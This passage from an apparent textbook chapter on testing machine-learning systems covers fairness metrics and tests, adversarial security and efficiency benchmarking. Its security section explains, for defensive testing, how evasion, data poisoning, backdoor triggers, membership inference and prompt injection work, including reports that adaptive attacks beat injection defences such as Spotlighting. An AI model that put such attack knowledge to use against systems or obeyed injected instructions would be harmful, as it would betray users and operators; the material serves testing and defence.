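|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on defendants who did not reoffend. Among them, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have been labelled higher risk, and individuals have no control over how often others in their group reoffend. After adjusting for prior crimes, age, gender and actual reoffending, ProPublica still found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score. Reoffending was also measured by new arrests, so any bias in policing would make Black defendants look riskier than they were.

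Northpointe argues that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Flagged defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates, and other researchers found that COMPAS was well calibrated for both. Chouldechova notes that calibration is an accepted standard for fairness in educational and psychological testing. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that without calibration, a judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race. Equalising the false positive rates would mean a higher cut-off for Black defendants. A court might then detain a White defendant and release a Black defendant with a higher risk of reoffending.

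ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* disputes the comparison of raw reoffending rates. After adjusting for age, gender and prior crimes, its reporters found that Black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable White defendants. This test differs from calibration, so both findings can be true.

Chouldechova's identity shows that, with these base rates and equal precision, some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable, but it doesn't determine the size of the imbalance. If both groups had had the overall precision of 61% and the overall miss rate of 37%, their false positive rates would have been 42% and 26%. Base rates alone would have produced a gap of 16 points, compared with the actual 21. The gap in missed reoffenders doesn't follow from the identity, but using a single cut-off for both groups tends to create one, because a larger share of the higher-risk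 group's scores lie above the cut-off.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error in ProPublica's data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the precision figures but barely affects the false positive rates or the share of reoffenders missed, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Which measure matters more depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference between the groups is then

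(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates)

If sentences could vary by 12 months, then on ProPublica's figures Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 2.6 months more than White defendants who would not reoffend. If a flag led to help instead of punishment, the greater concern might be the White reoffenders the tool missed.

Calibration is a sensible minimum for a tool whose users rely on its probabilities, but it does not make the tool fair by itself. A tool that gave every applicant their group's average rate, 8% in group A and 18% in group B, would be perfectly calibrated within each group, yet it would ignore everything else about the applicant.

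### Tests for unfairness

Chen and colleagues point out that fairness testing has a harder oracle problem than ordinary testing, because the tester must compare outputs for different people and different definitions require different oracles. The main methods also need different information:

| Test | Outcome labels | Group membership | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group comparison | For error rates, but not approval rates | Recorded for each person | Outputs only |
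| Subgroup search | For error rates, but not approval rates | Recorded for several attributes at once | Outputs only |
| Paired inputs | No | An attribute the tester can change | Ability to submit inputs |
| Formal verification | No | An attribute that the model uses | Full access |

A group comparison should include confidence intervals. The standard error of the difference between two rates r_A and r_B, measured on n_A and n_B people, is

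√(r_A(1 − r_A) / n_A + r_B(1 − r_B) / n_B)

The loan model's false positive rates differ by 5.3 points between the groups, plus or minus 1.4, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The true positive rates are equal in the test, but the margin of error on their difference is 6.3 points because the groups have only 640 and 360 defaulters, so the test could have missed a real gap of several points. In a group of 100 applicants with 18 defaulters, the margin of error on that group's true positive rate alone would be about 23 points.

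Comparing one attribute at a time can miss combinations. Suppose a model wrongly flags 2% of the younger women and older men who repay, but 10% of the older women and younger men. If the four groups are equally large, the false positive rate is 6% for women, men, younger people and older people alike. A subgroup search looks for such combinations, but there are many of them. Five attributes with three values each define

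(3 + 1)⁵ − 1 = 1,023

groups, since the search can fix each attribute at any of its values or ignore it. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 51 groups will fail even when the model treats them all alike. As in the search for hidden miscalibration, the tester can look for bad groups in one sample and confirm them in another. This does not help with groups that have too few members to test.

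Many teams do not know which groups their users belong to, and some are not legally allowed to ask. US credit rules, for example, have generally barred lenders from asking about race or sex outside mortgage lending. Guessing group membership from names or addresses usually makes a gap look smaller than it is, because some guesses are wrong. If one in five of the people assigned to each group belonged to the other, the loan model's 5.3-point gap would appear as 3.2 points. Testing still requires a record of protected attributes even when the model does not use them. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the health algorithm's bias because the hospital had recorded patients' race.

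When outcomes or group records are missing, a tester can generate pairs of inputs that differ in a protected attribute and check whether the decision changes. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, demonstrate this on a small hiring program. The program uses only years of experience and the rank of the applicant's college, where a lower number is better. It hires anyone from a college ranked 5 or better, and anyone else for whom

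years of experience − college rank > −5

In the artificial population, belonging to a certain ethnic group worsens the rank of the college an applicant attends by five places. An applicant with 12 years of experience from the college ranked 16th scores −4 and gets the job. Had the same applicant belonged to that group, they would have attended the college ranked 21st, scored −9 and been rejected.

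Akash and colleagues generated 30,000 such pairs, and the decision changed in 2,250 of them. Altering only ethnicity would have changed no decisions, because the program never reads it. Their tool, Remi, learned rules describing where the changes occur. Using these rules to block or correct decisions reduced the unequal pairs from 2,250 to 2. For neural networks, where nobody knows the true rules, the reduction was 40% to 70%. The hiring example is also unusually easy to test because its programmers wrote down how ethnicity affects college rank. In real data, the tester has to assume that relationship, and a wrong assumption produces misleading pairs.

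Paired inputs can also test language models that screen job applications. A tester can submit the same CV under names associated with different groups and compare how often the model recommends an interview. A language model may respond differently to the same prompt, so a single changed answer proves little and the tester has to repeat each pair many times. Names can also suggest age or social class, which makes it hard to attribute a gap to race or sex alone.

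Generated pairs can expose unfairness but cannot rule it out. Formal verification can, at least for some kinds of model. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, study models that add up the outputs of many decision trees, a popular choice for data in tables. Each tree asks questions such as "is income below €2,000?", so together the trees divide all possible inputs into boxes within which the prediction is constant. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, looks for pairs of boxes that violate this rule:

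if x and x′ differ in a protected attribute, every other attribute i differs by at most ε_i, and the model's confidence in its prediction for x exceeds κ, then h(x) = h(x′)

The confidence limit κ leaves out cases near the cut-off, where a changed decision may be legitimate. The method calculates the share of confident predictions that satisfy the rule. If it runs out of time, it still gives lower and upper bounds on that share.

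The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Zhao and colleagues tested models with 50 trees, each at most three questions deep, which allows up to 8⁵⁰ combinations of answers, though many are impossible. The result also counts all possible inputs equally, so a violation rate of 1% could affect no real applicants or a large share of them. Because the other attributes can change only within fixed limits, a model can pass while using postcodes outside those limits as a stand-in for race.

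### Do recommended repairs hold up?

Developers often follow general advice, such as removing the protected attribute or setting a separate cut-off for each group. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such advice still works when the data change slightly. For each of six datasets on subjects such as income, reoffending and exam results, the researchers inferred several causal graphs (diagrams showing which variables affect others). The data often did not show the direction of a link, such as whether gender influences occupation or the reverse. The researchers generated artificial datasets from the different graphs, trained models on them and searched for cases where a practice helped on one dataset but failed on a similar one.

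Removing gender from the income data narrowed the gap in true positive rates by 13 points under one graph and widened it by 9 under another. Setting separate cut-offs held up in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and learning method, and a technique that tries to equalise errors while preserving calibration held up in 2. No training setting was reliably fair across datasets. The effects varied much less when the team used only the original data, so an ordinary test would have made the advice look more dependable.

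The search looked for counterexamples, so 5 out of 15 does not mean that separate cut-offs usually fail. The causal models also assumed no hidden variables. A cautious reading is that a team should use its own data to measure the effect of a repair, and do so again when those data change.

### Can a metric capture injustice?

Critics object that a model can satisfy a fairness metric and still be part of an unjust practice. Equal error rates don't settle whether a court should detain people because of what they might do. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and warns that a tool can meet a formal criterion and still harm one group disproportionately, depending on how it is used.

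Many people also mean more by fairness than the metrics cover. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States about insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Participants preferred human decisions in three of the four settings, partly because a person can consider circumstances that data leave out. They also connected fairness with privacy and resistance to manipulation, and regarded unfair results as failures of accuracy.

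Defenders of measurement reply that it can expose injustice that would otherwise stay hidden. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites the health-cost study as an example, and also describes an algorithm built to reduce racial disparities in the diagnosis of pain. Relying on human judgement does not avoid the problem either, since the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues applies equally to people who assign risk scores. In the health programme, doctors made the final decisions for many patients, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% with random selection among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% with selection of those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score.

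This is a good reason to reject the claim that metrics are useless, but they can still be insufficient. The health algorithm was well calibrated for cost in both groups, and researchers saw the injustice only when they asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

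## Security: failures caused by an attacker

An attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail, so a security test has to search for the worst case instead of averaging over a sample.

Suppose applicants can change a few fields on the lender's form, such as the purpose of the loan, their living costs and their phone number. The lender takes the 1,000 applicants its model flagged in the original test, makes one random edit to each application and runs the model again. The model no longer flags 20 of them. The lender then runs a search program that tries many edits per applicant and keeps the ones that lower the predicted probability of default. After this search, the model no longer flags 350 of the applicants.

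Both figures are correct. The first estimates how often an accidental edit changes the decision, and the second counts applicants who could change it on purpose. If 60% of the 350 are defaulters, as among all flagged applicants, their edits reduce the number of defaulters the model catches from 600 to 390 out of 1,000. A lender that monitored only accuracy would hardly notice the attack, since accuracy falls just from 92% to 91.3%. The drop is small because the edits also clear 140 people who would have repaid.

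### Threat models

The search needs limits. If applicants could change every field, they could all submit the record of a perfect borrower, and any model would fail. A threat model sets these limits by specifying what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on predictive models by three goals. An attack on integrity makes the model give answers that suit the attacker. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely and reliable service, for example with inputs that waste computation. An attack on privacy (called confidentiality in traditional computer security) extracts restricted information about the training data or the model. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which someone gets around a developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

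Siva Kumar and colleagues define integrity as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. That definition covers someone who tampers with the training data, but not an applicant who lies on a form, because the applicant does not modify the system. NIST's definition covers both.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack they know everything about the model, including its parameters, while in a black-box attack they can at most send inputs and see the answers. The lender's applicants have only black-box access, but the lender should run white-box tests too, because keeping the parameters secret is weak protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers can often build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it and use them successfully on the real one. Recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

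When researchers test image models against attacks, they usually limit how much each colour value can change. A lender testing its model has to decide which fields an applicant can change and which combinations of values are possible. If an edit makes an applicant's total debt smaller than their car loan, the lender's software would presumably reject the form, so a test that counts such edits as successful attacks overstates the risk.

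A threat model can also be too narrow. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had disguised, mostly by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring. A test that allowed only tiny changes to each pixel would have missed these methods.

The tests for the main attacks differ in what the tester changes and measures:

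| Attack | What the tester does | What the tester measures | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Searches for allowed changes to an input that produce a wrong answer | Share of cases still correct after the search | The share is below the required level |
| Poisoning | Alters a fixed share of the training records and retrains | Overall accuracy, and predictions for the targeted cases | Accuracy drops by more than the limit, or targeted predictions change |
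| Backdoor | Plants a trigger during training, then adds it to test inputs | Attack success with the trigger, and accuracy without it | The trigger reliably produces the attacker's answer |
| Leakage | Tries to tell training records from other records | True positive rate at a very low false positive rate | The true positive rate is clearly above the false positive rate |
| Injected instructions | Puts instructions into material that a language model will read | Share of attempts in which the system obeys | The system takes a forbidden action more often than the limit allows, which may be never |

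### Worst-case loss

Ordinary training and testing concern the average loss over cases,

average loss = E[L(θ, x, y)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L is the penalty for its answer to input x when the label is y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an attacker first add a change δ from a set S of allowed changes:

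worst-case loss = E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

This is still an average over cases, but it uses the highest loss that any allowed change can cause in each case. If L is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, then 1 minus this average is the robust accuracy, the share of cases that the model gets right under every allowed change.

Testers can rarely check every allowed change to an input. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can change by up to eight in either direction, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² versions of the image. Testers therefore search for a harmful change, usually by projected gradient descent. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each number would increase the loss. The search changes the numbers slightly in the directions that increase the loss, moves the input back inside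 the allowed set S if it has left, and repeats.

Such a search can miss the worst input, and Mądry and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain an attack has found it. So

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

Passing an attack test therefore puts only an upper bound on a model's security. The lender knows that at most 650 of its 1,000 flags withstand tampering, and a better search for attacks could lower that number.

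Combining attacks tightens the bound. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and using the most successful one for each input. Suppose the lender's search used two methods that unflagged 200 and 250 applicants, with 100 applicants in both groups. Together the methods unflagged 350 applicants, but the lender would have counted only 250 if it had reported the better method alone.

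### Defences that failed stronger tests

Many published defences against evasion passed their designers' tests but later failed harder ones. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers evaded ten methods for detecting altered inputs and later circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018.

Designers responded by testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had undergone such tests, and circumvented every one. Their attacks were simpler than the designers' own and used only known techniques. The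 designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The thirteen were not a random sample, but Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had initially selected, so they omitted none that held.

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, shows how a weak test can mislead. Each layer of the network keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Small changes in the input then make the outputs jump, so the gradient no longer leads towards harmful inputs, although those inputs still exist. *Mind the box* (2021) gives results for a model with this defence that was 79.4% accurate on unaltered images. It kept 78.6% accuracy against one attack, so a designer who ran only that attack would have reported an almost perfect defence. Accuracy was about 33% against two other attacks and 20.2% against Square Attack, which doesn't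 use gradients. It was 16.9% when an image counted as correct only if every attack on it failed.

Overconfidence can hide the gradient by accident. With the log loss, the gradient shrinks toward zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and the computer eventually rounds it to zero, leaving the attacker's search with no direction to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports an image model whose gradient was rounded to zero for nearly every input value. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, as temperature scaling does, changed none of its decisions, but the attack began to work and the measured robust accuracy fell.

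### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that a test would depend less on the tester's skill. It combines Square Attack with three gradient-based attacks, two that adjust their own step size and one that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as proof of security.

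The leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. On its main CIFAR-10 list, attackers may move each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255:

| Model | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Second place: the first model with an added filter | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
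| 16th place | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under AutoAttack, the filter seemed to improve the leading model by 1.6 points. An attack adapted to the filter removed that gain and left the model slightly worse than it was without the filter. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench records a fall in robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the leading model's 42.66%.

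The top of the list has changed little. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) had the same model in first place in June, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found in July that the newest of the 98 defended models dated from 2024. Researchers may have run out of ideas or lost interest in small photographs. Most of the leading models use adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it the correct answers to the altered inputs. This has lasted better than other defences. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network in 2017, and RobustBench lists a model from their paper at 44.04%.

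Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. RobustBench's maintainers reply that a standard test, AutoAttack, is accurate for most models if the leaderboard restricts which kinds may enter, and they invite adaptive attacks as a supplement. In 95 of the leaderboard's 99 entries, the best known attack's result is within half a point of AutoAttack's. This supports the maintainers less than it seems to, because a model's AutoAttack score usually remains the best known result if nobody has designed an attack for that model.

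### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer to a given input. Because it covers all such changes, it gives a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

The accuracy under attack of one model on RobustBench is known to within 0.4 percentage points. Its designers proved that it classifies at least 32.24% of images correctly under every allowed change, and attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.64%. But the model is only 44.73% accurate on unaltered images.

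Randomised smoothing can certify larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a probability p above one half, then no change shorter than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and p = 99%, the certified length is 0.58. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2.7 steps per number on the scale of 0 to 255. Covering the 8 steps that RobustBench allows would take noise three times as strong, which would obscure much of the picture. The tester must also estimate p from many noisy copies, so each certificate costs far more computing than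 a prediction, and it holds with high confidence, not with certainty.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* considers certified distances typically too small to cover even changes that people cannot see. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that researchers have also attacked certified defences. The proofs still hold, because an attacker can make a change that is larger than the certified distance but still inconspicuous. A certificate also applies to only one trained model, so a team that retrains has to certify again. Le and Cao found that the share of inputs that can be certified can vary widely between random seeds.

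### Poisoned training data and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the data a model learns from. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. When malicious records made up 8% of the training data, the recommended dose changed by 75% for half of the patients.

Suppose a broker supplies 2% of the lender's training records. To test for poisoning, the lender lets a tester rewrite those records, retrains the model and compares it with one trained on the originals. Retraining with a new random seed can shift accuracy by about 0.2 points, so the lender needs to train several models on each version of the data. An attacker who wants one particular loan approved may leave overall accuracy unchanged, so the tester must also name some target applicants in advance and check whether their predictions change.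 The test records should come from a source other than the broker, because false labels in them could make a poisoned model look accurate.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the trigger in the loan model is a specific combination of loan purpose, postcode and ending of the loan amount. With 50 purposes, 1,000 postcodes and 100 possible endings, there are five million combinations. If all were equally common, the chance that at least one of the lender's 10,000 test applicants had the trigger would be about 0.2%, so measuring held-out accuracy would almost certainly not detect the backdoor.

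A team can test whether its training process resists backdoors by planting one itself. It adds a trigger to some training records and trains a model. It then adds the trigger to the applications of, say, 600 defaulters whom an untampered model would flag. If the new model approves 570 of them, the attack success rate is 95%, even if accuracy on ordinary applications is still 92%. The team should also run the untampered model on the applications with the trigger, since it might approve some of them merely because the trigger, such as a different postcode, makes the applicant look safer.

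A model bought from a supplier is harder to test, because the buyer doesn't know what trigger to look for. The buyer can search for small changes that make the model give the same answer to many different inputs, but finding none doesn't prove that the model has no trigger.

### Leakage of training records

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. For the lender, a correct guess could reveal that someone had taken out a loan. Models tend to fit the records they trained on better than new ones, so the attack computes a score for the record, usually from the model's loss, and compares it with a threshold. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains that early attacks used one threshold for every record, although some records are easy to predict whether or not the model has trained on them. The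 likelihood ratio attack by Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, instead asks how much more probable the score is if the record was in the training data:

likelihood ratio = P(score | record was in) / P(score | record was not in)

To estimate these probabilities, the tester trains other models with and without the record.

Average accuracy is a misleading measure of such attacks. Suppose a tester tries two of them on 10,000 training records, called members, and 10,000 other records:

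| | Members identified | Non-members wrongly identified | Average accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Second attack | 100 | 1 | 50.5% | 99% |

The first attack does better on average, but four in ten of its claims are false, so it reveals little about any individual. The second is barely better than random guessing on average, but it exposes 100 people with near certainty. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, and found that most earlier attacks did poorly by this standard. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links this measure to the question in EU data protection law of whether someone is reasonably likely to single out an individual.

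*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that even this measure does not account for how rare members usually are. If the lender's 10,000 records came from a population of 10 million, the second attack would correctly identify 100 people as members and wrongly identify about 999, a precision of 9%. The objection is sound for an attacker who knows nothing about the people on the list, but one who already suspects that a neighbour borrowed from this lender starts with much better odds.

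An attack can also disprove a claim of differential privacy. The definition given earlier covers every possible result, including an attack's identification of someone as a member. It follows that

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate, so ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate)

For the first attack, this gives an ε of at least 0.4. For the second, it gives at least 4.6, or about 3 after allowing for the uncertainty of a rate based on one false positive, so a supplier that claimed ε = 1 would be wrong. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) audits such claims by running a procedure many times on two datasets and deriving a lower bound on the privacy loss from the attacker's error rates.

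As with evasion, this is only a lower bound on the risk, because a low value may just mean that the attack was weak. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (September 2026) reported a new attack whose true positive rate, at low false positive rates, was more than 25% higher than that of strong earlier attacks. A model that had seemed safe against the earlier attacks would need another test. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) warns that the standard procedure for such tests often requires training too many models to be practical.

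### Injected instructions

A language model that summarises a document may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in it, which is called prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants an answer that the developer has forbidden. To test for prompt injection, a tester plants an instruction to do something harmless but easy to detect, gives the system an ordinary task and checks its records for the planted action. Checking only the written answer could miss the action, because the system may not mention it.

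Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against injection and jailbreaks. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, often on a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences were Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The more than 500 participants in a contest also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

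Automated attacks on image models work better than any a person could devise by hand. For language models, Nasr and colleagues found that skilled people still routinely outperformed automated methods. They also found that gradient-based attacks were unreliable because text changes in whole words rather than small steps. A convincing test therefore needs human attackers, which makes it expensive and hard to repeat.

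Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit the attackers' computing or study how little an attack would need to succeed. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so their figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences. A defence that fails under these conditions may still stop a casual attacker. But a lender whose language model reads applicants' letters should assume that some injected instruction will eventually work, and test what the model could do next, such as approve a loan or send out another customer's file.

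## Efficiency: time, memory, energy and cost

An efficiency failure occurs when a model gives a correct answer but uses more time, memory, energy or money than the application allows. Suppose a price-comparison website asks several lenders for a decision and leaves out any lender that takes more than a second. A lender whose model takes two seconds loses the website's customers, however good its predictions are. The same model would be fast enough for a lender that sends its decisions by post.

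### Slow requests and averages

The lender times 10,000 requests to its loan model. The model answers 9,800 of them in 50 milliseconds and the other 200 in 2,000 milliseconds, so

mean = (9,800 × 50 + 200 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 89 milliseconds

The median and 95th percentile are both 50 milliseconds. Only the 99th percentile, at 2,000 milliseconds, shows the problem. The slow requests also take 400 of the 890 seconds of processing. Answering them in 50 milliseconds each would cut the lender's total processing time by 44%.

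Delays spread when one service depends on others. Suppose the lender's application page makes ten calls of this kind, to check identity, income, past debts and so on, and can't respond until the last one finishes. If the calls are independent, the chance that at least one is slow is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

In practice the calls may share an overloaded server and be slow together. If they always were, only 2% of pages would be late.

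A short test can miss the slow requests entirely. A sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none.

### What makes a model slow or expensive

Larger models do more arithmetic for each answer. For example, one image network in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) needs 2 billion operations to classify a small photograph, and another needs 20 billion.

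The time and energy a neural network uses depend partly on the hardware. Cinà and colleagues cite a finding that, on average, 44% of the operations in neural networks add or multiply by zero and so don't affect the answer. A chip designed to skip these operations processed 1.37 times as many images per second and used half the energy. On such a chip, the time and energy needed for a prediction depend on the input, because some inputs produce more zeros than others.

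Graphics processors are most efficient when they handle many requests together, but the first request in a batch has to wait for the rest. Suppose a processor takes 50 milliseconds for one request and 100 milliseconds for a batch of 16. Batching raises its capacity from 20 requests a second to 160. If requests arrive evenly at 100 a second, a batch takes 150 milliseconds to fill, so the first request is completed 250 milliseconds after it arrives. At night, with 10 requests a second, filling the batch would take 1.5 seconds, and the operator would do better to process it before it is full.

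A language model generates its answer one token at a time, which means that

response time = time to first token + (number of tokens − 1) × time per further token

Long inputs add to the first term. NVIDIA (2026) describes 230 recorded sessions in which AI agents wrote code or did office tasks. The median input grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. Operators can store and reuse earlier computations, but that takes memory.

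Software faults can slow a system without changing its predictions. If an update makes the lender's service reload the model from disk for every request, a test that checks only outputs will still pass. A team can catch such a slowdown by timing the same requests on the old and new versions, using the same machine. Software also affects speed a good deal when nothing is broken. Rißka reports in *MLPerf Inference v6.1* that the same Intel hardware ran up to 36% faster in one industry benchmark in September 2026 than in the previous round.

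### Measuring under load

A tester should time each request from the user's side, so that the result includes time spent in a queue. In the simplest queueing model, with one server, random arrivals and randomly varying processing times,

average response time = average processing time / (1 − share of time the server is busy)

A server that takes 50 milliseconds to process a request responds in 100 milliseconds on average when it is busy half the time, and in 500 milliseconds when it is busy 90% of the time. A latency figure therefore means little unless the tester also states the load.

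Memory use also depends on load, and the peak matters more than the average because a program that runs out of memory usually crashes. A language model with 7 billion parameters of two bytes each needs 14 GB to store them. If it also stores half a megabyte for every token in a conversation, one conversation of 8,000 tokens brings the total to 18 GB, and 32 such conversations at once bring it to 142 GB. A test with a single user would badly underestimate how much memory the lender has to buy.

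Energy per request is average power divided by throughput. A server that draws 300 watts while handling 2 requests a second uses 150 joules per request. If it draws 600 watts at 20 requests a second, it uses 30 joules per request. The financial cost per request also falls as throughput rises, since a rented server costs the same per hour whether or not anyone is using it.

### MLPerf

The industry group MLCommons runs MLPerf Inference, a set of public tests in which companies submit timings for their own systems. Each test fixes a dataset and a minimum accuracy, and in the division meant for comparing hardware, everyone must use the same model. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* describes four patterns of requests:

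| Scenario | How requests arrive | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Single stream | One at a time, each after the last has finished | 90th percentile latency |
| Multiple stream | Eight at a time, each set after the last has finished | 99th percentile latency |
| Server | At random times | Highest request rate at which 99% of answers meet a time limit |
| Offline | All at once | Throughput |

The lender's service would score an excellent 50 milliseconds in the single-stream test, because fewer than 10% of its requests are slow. It would fail the server test with a one-second limit at any request rate, because 2% of its answers are late. The server test sends at least 270,336 requests, enough to estimate a 1% share of late answers to within about 0.04 percentage points.

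The accuracy requirement stops companies from speeding up a model by compressing it until it makes many more errors, but it applies only to average accuracy. Under the 2024 rules, an image classification system had to keep 99% of the original model's accuracy and answer within 15 milliseconds. One large language model was allowed two seconds for the first token and 200 milliseconds for each one after that, so a 500-token answer could take about 102 seconds.

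Time limits reduce throughput considerably. The trade site StorageReview reports that in the April 2026 MLPerf round, a system with 288 graphics processors generated 2,494,310 tokens a second offline and 1,555,110, or 38% fewer, in the server scenario, which limits response time. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, the three big chipmakers' results in that round are only partly comparable because the companies chose different systems, models and scenarios.

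A record 30 organisations took part in the next round, published on September 16, 2026. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) describes two new tests. One times the whole process of searching a document collection and writing an answer from it, and the other runs a coding agent on a small local machine. Rißka estimates that results were about 5.7 times those of a year earlier.

MLPerf is also a public energy benchmark, but companies don't have to submit energy results. Those that do must measure the whole system's power at the wall socket while the speed test runs. MLCommons does not accept a chip's rated power instead. Few companies have taken part. insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024) reports 31 power results in the August 2024 round, from only three systems. Digital Matters notes that MLCommons's announcement of the September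 2026 results contains no energy figures or prices.

Without energy figures, a faster chip can look like a more efficient one. In the September round, NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin system was up to 2.5 or 3.7 times as fast as its predecessor, the GB300, depending on the test. But according to Rißka, the new chip's power limit is 2,300 watts, compared with 1,400 for the old one. Per watt of rated power, the new system was therefore up to about 1.5 or 2.3 times as fast.

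A newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, tests systems over a network connection, as a customer would use them, at several levels of load. Companies must submit at least seven measured points, according to the software company Nutanix. MLCommons (2026) plots these points as steps instead of joining them with a smooth line, which could imply performance that nobody has achieved. MLCommons's co-founder David Kanter told Nutanix that this prevents misrepresentation of 20% to 30%.

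NVIDIA's November 2026 results, provisional for the new system, compare the same two generations of hardware running the language model Kimi K3. Each system had to deliver an average of at least 50 tokens a second to every user:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, all users | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
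| Time to first token, 90th percentile | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Provisioned power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Provisioned energy per token | 2.4 J | 27.1 J |

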